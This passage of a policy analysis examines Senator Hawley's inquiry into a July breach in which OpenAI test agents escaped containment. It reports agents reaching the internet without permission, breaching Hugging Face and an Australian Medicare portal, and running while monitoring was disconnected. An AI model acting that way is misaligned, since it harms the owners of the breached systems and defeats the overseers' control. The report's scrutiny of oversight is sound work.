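Progressive groups welcomed the investigation but considered it "only a start", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). Such groups had been asking for more since July. FedScoop reported that dozens of public interest groups, progressive organizations and academics had urged Congress in an open letter to investigate the breach and find out whether AI development and testing need stronger safeguards and independent oversight. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted "safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill".

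The investigation couldn't satisfy that demand by itself, because a subcommittee can't impose safeguards. Hawley responded by proposing a liability bill, but he announced it on September 29, two days before OpenAI's answers were due, so he had chosen a remedy before seeing them. This is defensible, since the August report already showed that OpenAI's safeguards had failed, but it weakens the idea that Congress needed the investigation to decide what to do.

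OpenAI's answers to Hawley could still have changed the details. For instance, if the records showed that nobody had approved the July restart, a rule about who must approve dangerous tests might help more than another right to sue. The "only a start" critics will be right if the inquiry produces neither a binding law nor a public report that others could use to write one.

### Hawley and his own party

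President Trump relied on voluntary commitments. In June he signed an executive order asking leading AI companies to let the government review new models 30 days before release. Hours later, Hawley spoke near the White House in front of senior administration officials, attacking the direction AI was taking and urging his party to act, according to an account published by American Compass, a conservative policy group.

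On September 29, the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Hawley announced his liability bill the same day and held his hearing the next day. Roll Call described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, was closer to him on this point and said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

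Hawley was less isolated in his concern about AI's risks than in his proposed remedy. Trump had dismissed AI's dangers as a "hoax", but Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays an MS NOW report in which more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Senate majority leader John Thune on the most advanced models: "Guardrails there make sense to me." Thune's opinion mattered more than most because he could schedule a vote on Hawley's bills. But senators who support guardrails may not support letting people sue OpenAI.

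The other three Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were cautious. At the hearing, Scott repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party and said the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa supported stronger safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ashley Moody of Florida was more interested in fraud and harm to children, and asked about information sharing and incident reporting. Hawley would have needed all three to win a party-line vote on a subpoena.

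Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the full committee, shared Republicans' concern about China and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media was unlikely to let rogue agents run loose in its economy. His argument is reasonable for agents the public can use but less convincing for secret tests, since a government can censor chatbots strictly and still take risks in its laboratories.

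Competition with China is a poor objection to the investigation itself. Answering 16 questions takes up lawyers' time but doesn't slow the training of a model. The investigation could hurt American companies if Hawley's staff leaked technical secrets, though a confidentiality agreement would reduce that risk. The objection is stronger against Hawley's bills, because testing requirements and lawsuits could delay new models. Evidence that such rules were helping Chinese laboratories gain on American ones would support Ernst, while strict Chinese controls on agents would support Gallego.

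Political reporters often mention Hawley as a possible presidential candidate in 2028, which is a reason to suspect ambition. But he was asking Altman about liability in May 2023, long before AI was a major election issue, and he has opposed a president who is popular with Republican voters. He has been careful in opposing Trump, telling Axios in January that he had discussed electricity costs and child safety with him and appreciated his position on the cost to consumers.

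Hawley's questions can be good whatever his motives, but his motives could affect how long he keeps asking them. A letter and a hearing get a senator on television, while reading thousands of internal messages and writing a careful report gets much less attention. If Hawley published OpenAI's replies and explained where they fell short, it would be hard to dismiss the investigation as a campaign stunt.

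## How OpenAI responded and what became of the investigation

OpenAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment on Hawley's letter. The same day, its spokesperson Nate Evans emailed a short statement to the Associated Press. ABC News carried the statement, and Kapko also received it. Evans called the breach an important moment for AI safety and a warning about increasingly capable AI. He said OpenAI had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened".

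Evans did not say whether OpenAI would answer the 16 questions. The Associated Press presented his statement as a response to both Hawley and Van Hollen. However, Van Hollen wanted technical information for federal agencies, which a report on the July breach could not provide.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

On September 9, the day before Hawley's letter became public, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress to regulate the few laboratories, including OpenAI, that build the most capable models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he proposed mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Given the timing, he was probably not responding to Hawley, though Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected the proposal to the recent incidents with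 OpenAI's agents.

Lehane proposed requiring a company to notify "affected parties" in writing if its model, during development or evaluation, bypassed another organization's security controls without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This requirement, meant for breaches like the one in July, is narrower than the summary in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

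The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, but OpenAI would have owed notice only to the victims, not to Congress or the public. The German wiki probably wouldn't qualify, because its software let anyone edit the pages and the agents had no security controls to get around. Even the Modal customer whose application the agents took over on July 9 might fall outside the rule, since that application had no password.

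Lehane wrote that OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still working out which ones to include. Such reporting could close some of these gaps. He did not answer Hawley's question to Altman about who should pay for the damage.

### The hearing and the empty chair

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on September 30. According to Liu, Hawley said Altman had turned down an invitation to testify. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing* (Jha, 2026) reported that Hawley criticized Altman for staying away.

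Altman was also avoiding an Australian Senate inquiry into AI that followed a breach of the country's Medicare system. Two days before Hawley's hearing, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither he nor Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would attend. Anthropic had asked for another date.

Altman had been willing to talk to senators in July. *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026) reported that he was meeting some of them on July 29, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, to discuss the company's upcoming models. A meeting like that is much less risky for a chief executive than a hearing, where he would answer under oath and other investigators could use the transcript. Several state attorneys general were already looking into the breach, so OpenAI's lawyers had an ordinary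 reason to advise him not to testify. But senators lost the chance to ask him in public who had approved the July restart.

None of the five witnesses could have explained OpenAI's decisions. Chris Painter of METR came closest, but his team had not examined them. According to Liu, Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas the figure in METR's report was tens of thousands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, talked about a future in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

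Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave the testimony most relevant to how companies should run such tests. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring during training and testing, and preserving people's ability to read a model's reasoning. When Ruben Gallego asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning researchers had found partly unintelligible the year before.

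The hearing was useful for discussing new laws, but it came too early to help much with the investigation. OpenAI's answers were due the next day, so unless the company had replied early, Hawley could not ask the witnesses whether those answers were accurate. A second hearing in October or November, once Hawley had OpenAI's replies, would have made better use of Painter's knowledge.

### What happened after October 1

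As of early December 2026, neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have published a written answer to the 16 questions. There is also no public sign that OpenAI handed over documents or privately briefed Hawley's staff, or that the investigation led to a subpoena or any findings.

OpenAI may still have replied. Companies often answer congressional committees privately and may hand over documents in batches for months after the deadline. If OpenAI asked for confidentiality, as Hawley let companies do in his chatbot inquiry, neither side could freely publish the material. The public information is consistent with a full private answer, a partial one or none.

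It is also unclear whether OpenAI answered Blumenthal by September 24. He released his questions, but no reply seems to be public. He had asked for two lists that outsiders could have checked, so if he received them, publishing even part of them would have been useful.

### How to judge an answer

OpenAI's exchange with House Democrats is the best guide to how it might answer Hawley, because both sides of the exchange are public. In an August 10 letter published by Casar's office, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other Democrats set a deadline of August 24. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. On September 2, Casar set a new deadline of September 15 for the questions he considered unanswered. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the second deadline.

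Casar called the reply "insufficient", which is a fair description of some of it but not all. The table compares some of the requests with what OpenAI had supplied by August 31, including the published reports it told Casar to read.

| What the House members asked for | What OpenAI had supplied | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| The logs of the breach | References to a conference talk, a blog post and several reports | No |
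| When the agents reached the internet and Hugging Face, and when OpenAI found out | Dates, and often times, in the August report | Yes |
| Which models took part and what each did | The names of both models and an outline of what each did | Mostly |
| The task prompt and scoring incentives | A description, without the wording | In part |
| How often the models had reached the internet without permission | An account of some incidents in May and June, but no total | In part |
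| How often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits | No total | No |
| How OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, on what date, and who did it | Nothing, according to Casar | No |
| An account of each case in which monitoring had been disconnected | Nothing, according to Casar | No |
| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency | No agency named, according to Casar | No |

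OpenAI was fairly open about what the agents had done but much less so about its own decisions. The worst omission is probably the Preparedness Framework rating. OpenAI must know whether it rated IM1 before the July tests, and it could have said so in a sentence without revealing a trade secret or helping a hacker, even if admitting that it never rated the model would have been embarrassing.

The missing totals are easier to excuse, because OpenAI was still discovering incidents in September and October and any number it gave in August would have been too low. But the House members had allowed for an incomplete count by asking what prevented a full accounting and, in their last question, what OpenAI still did not know about the breach. The company could have said how many cases it had found so far and how much of its records it had searched. Anthropic also left out a count of its own models'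 unauthorized actions, according to the office of Rep. Greg Casar, possibly because neither company was keeping one.

Casar was too hard on OpenAI in places. He complained about the footnote on the May and June incidents but overlooked the August report, which described several of them. His demand for the public release of the logs was also too broad, because they contained credentials and private files.

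He also criticized OpenAI for not committing to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no company could honestly promise. In the same passage he asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before such guardrails existed. Lehane partly answered a week later, writing that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". He did not say how OpenAI would decide that it was safe.

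The most useful part of Casar's September letter is its list of questions still open. Hawley's staff could make a similar list from any reply they received, marking each of the 16 questions as answered, partly answered or avoided, and send back only those not fully answered. They could also ask again about the ratings and the disconnected monitors, which OpenAI had already had one chance to explain.

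Casar could do little more than complain. The Next Web noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) that House Democrats needed the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to get AI executives under oath.

### What the states got

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman before any of the senators did. In a letter dated August 3 and sent on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records but did not demand that it hand anything over. They warned that a court could penalize the company for losing evidence.

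The attorneys general's formal warning to preserve records may have helped Hawley more than anything else OpenAI received that summer. It covered, among other things, concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing, which would include any written objection by an employee to the July restart. OpenAI received the warning five weeks before Hawley asked for internal communications. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to make sure that nobody suffered for reporting unlawful or harmful activities there, which might make an employee more willing to talk to investigators.

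They asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that push its models toward advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. Hawley made no such demand, as far as press accounts show. A complete stop would have kept OpenAI from measuring the risks of new models before release. A pause until someone had checked the isolation of the test machines would have been more sensible, and the request can be read that way because it would have let testing resume once OpenAI showed that the tests were controlled.

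Alabama then went further on its own and subpoenaed OpenAI, citing the state's consumer-protection law and ordering the company to appear with documents (Office of the Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena defined "OpenAI" to include six named entities and their employees and board members, so that the company could not easily leave out a record on the grounds that another part of the business held it.

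Katherine Robertson, chief counsel to Alabama's attorney general, said on September 16 that her office had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*, in the Alabama outlet Yellowhammer News). She was also unimpressed by technology executives asking for regulation: "In Alabama, we call that CYA," short for "cover your ass". Robertson was the Republican nominee for attorney general at the time, so she had an electoral reason to sound tough.

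Her complaint came only 23 days after the state announced the subpoena, and large companies often take longer than that to produce documents, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was stonewalling. The complaint does suggest that Hawley could not have expected a letter with no legal force to produce a complete set of documents in 22 days.

Unlike the Senate, Alabama can normally ask its own courts to enforce a subpoena without first winning a vote in a legislature. Robertson told CBS News that attorneys general have more agile tools than Congress. But she was investigating possible violations of consumer-protection law, and the victim in July was a company whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered, not a customer OpenAI had misled. OpenAI could argue that some of what Alabama wanted had little to do with consumers. Hawley's investigation was broader, so he would have had less trouble justifying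 a demand to know who approved a test.

### Hawley's earlier demand to OpenAI

Hawley had requested documents from OpenAI and four other companies on September 18, 2025, during his earlier inquiry into chatbots. He made that request as chair of a different subcommittee, the Judiciary panel on crime and counterterrorism, and gave the companies until October 17.

It is not publicly clear what OpenAI handed over. The visible results were the GUARD Act and more public pressure on chatbot companies. They did not include internal documents or a published finding about OpenAI.

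In both inquiries, Hawley wrote to a chief executive, gave the company about a month or less to respond, and held a hearing at which other people described the harm. In the chatbot case, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also turned down a chance to testify. Hawley told the companies then that his subcommittee expected their "full cooperation", but the record of that inquiry gives little reason to think that his letters alone will get a company to hand over evidence it wants to keep private.

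Hawley does seem to stay interested in a subject. He was still working on AI a year later, and he introduced a bill after each inquiry. A reader who wants new laws might therefore count the chatbot inquiry as a partial success, though it did much less to establish what executives knew.

### Whether later disclosures answered him

OpenAI publicly answered part of Hawley's request about other incidents, whether or not it meant to. By October 16, according to Forlini's report in Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The public had known of only a few on September 9.

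If OpenAI staff knew about a dozen cases by May and June, before the July restart, that decision looks much worse than it did in August, and Hawley's charge of recklessness is stronger. But OpenAI discovered some of the cases months after they happened, and those are better evidence of negligence than of recklessness. To tell which charge a case supports, Hawley would need to know when the agent acted and when anyone at OpenAI first found out.

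In one of the most serious cases to emerge, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in Australia in June, and the government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Lehane's proposed duty to notify victims seems to fit this case well, and a three-month delay would be hard to call prompt unless OpenAI had also taken three months to discover the breach.

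The 19 cases OpenAI published are a better answer than House Democrats got on August 31, and the company deserves some credit for continuing to look. Lehane wrote on September 9 that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting consequential incidents, and it later reported more of them. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and how to describe them. The list may not include every case, and nobody outside the company has reported checking whether it does.

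The disclosures help very little with the rest of Hawley's letter. The incident reports describe what an agent did in May, which doesn't show what a manager read in July, so they don't replace the internal communications Hawley asked for. They also don't settle who pays when an agent damages someone else's systems.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Hawley's Senate term runs until 2031, so he can keep asking questions, but he will lose the chairmanship and with it the power to call a hearing, direct the majority's staff or start the subpoena process. Another letter from him to Altman would have about as much force as Blumenthal's did in September.

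The handover may not happen on the first day, because senators have to pass a resolution assigning committee seats. In 2021, Republican chairs kept their posts for two weeks after Democrats took control because the leaders of the evenly divided Senate had not agreed on terms. Democrats won by a wide margin this time, so a long delay is unlikely.

Anything OpenAI sent to the subcommittee will stay there, because under the Senate's rules committee records belong to the Senate, and the chair must keep them separate from his own office files. The next chair could therefore read OpenAI's answers, compare them with its replies to Blumenthal and continue the investigation. If OpenAI never answered, the new chair would have only a letter whose deadline had passed and would probably want to send a new one.

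Andy Kim is the obvious candidate to take over the subcommittee, though the Democrats could choose someone else. Liu reported that Kim worried at the September hearing that policymakers did not know the full scale of incidents with AI agents because many might never become public. His concern is similar to Blumenthal's interest in a complete list. The full committee will also need a new leader because Gary Peters did not run for re-election.

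A change in party control could even make a subpoena easier to get. If the subcommittee keeps its current rules, the chair can issue one quickly with the agreement of the ranking member, who might well be Hawley. He would have trouble objecting to a subpoena for documents he had demanded himself. Blumenthal could also take the matter to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations if he becomes its chair again.

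House Democrats will gain even more, because most House chairs can issue subpoenas without the other party's agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Altman in November 2025 for information about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over rules that Jordan thought could restrict Americans' speech. A Democratic chair could subpoena the logs that Casar, who serves on the House Oversight Committee, failed to get in August.

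The breach will be six months old when new chairs take over, though, and they may prefer to investigate newer incidents or the Trump administration. Hawley can make it harder for his successors to drop the subject by publishing OpenAI's answers, or a list of the questions the company has not answered, before he gives up the chair. The Senate normally keeps unpublished committee records closed for at least 20 years, so if neither he nor a successor publishes the answers, the public may not see them until the 2040s.
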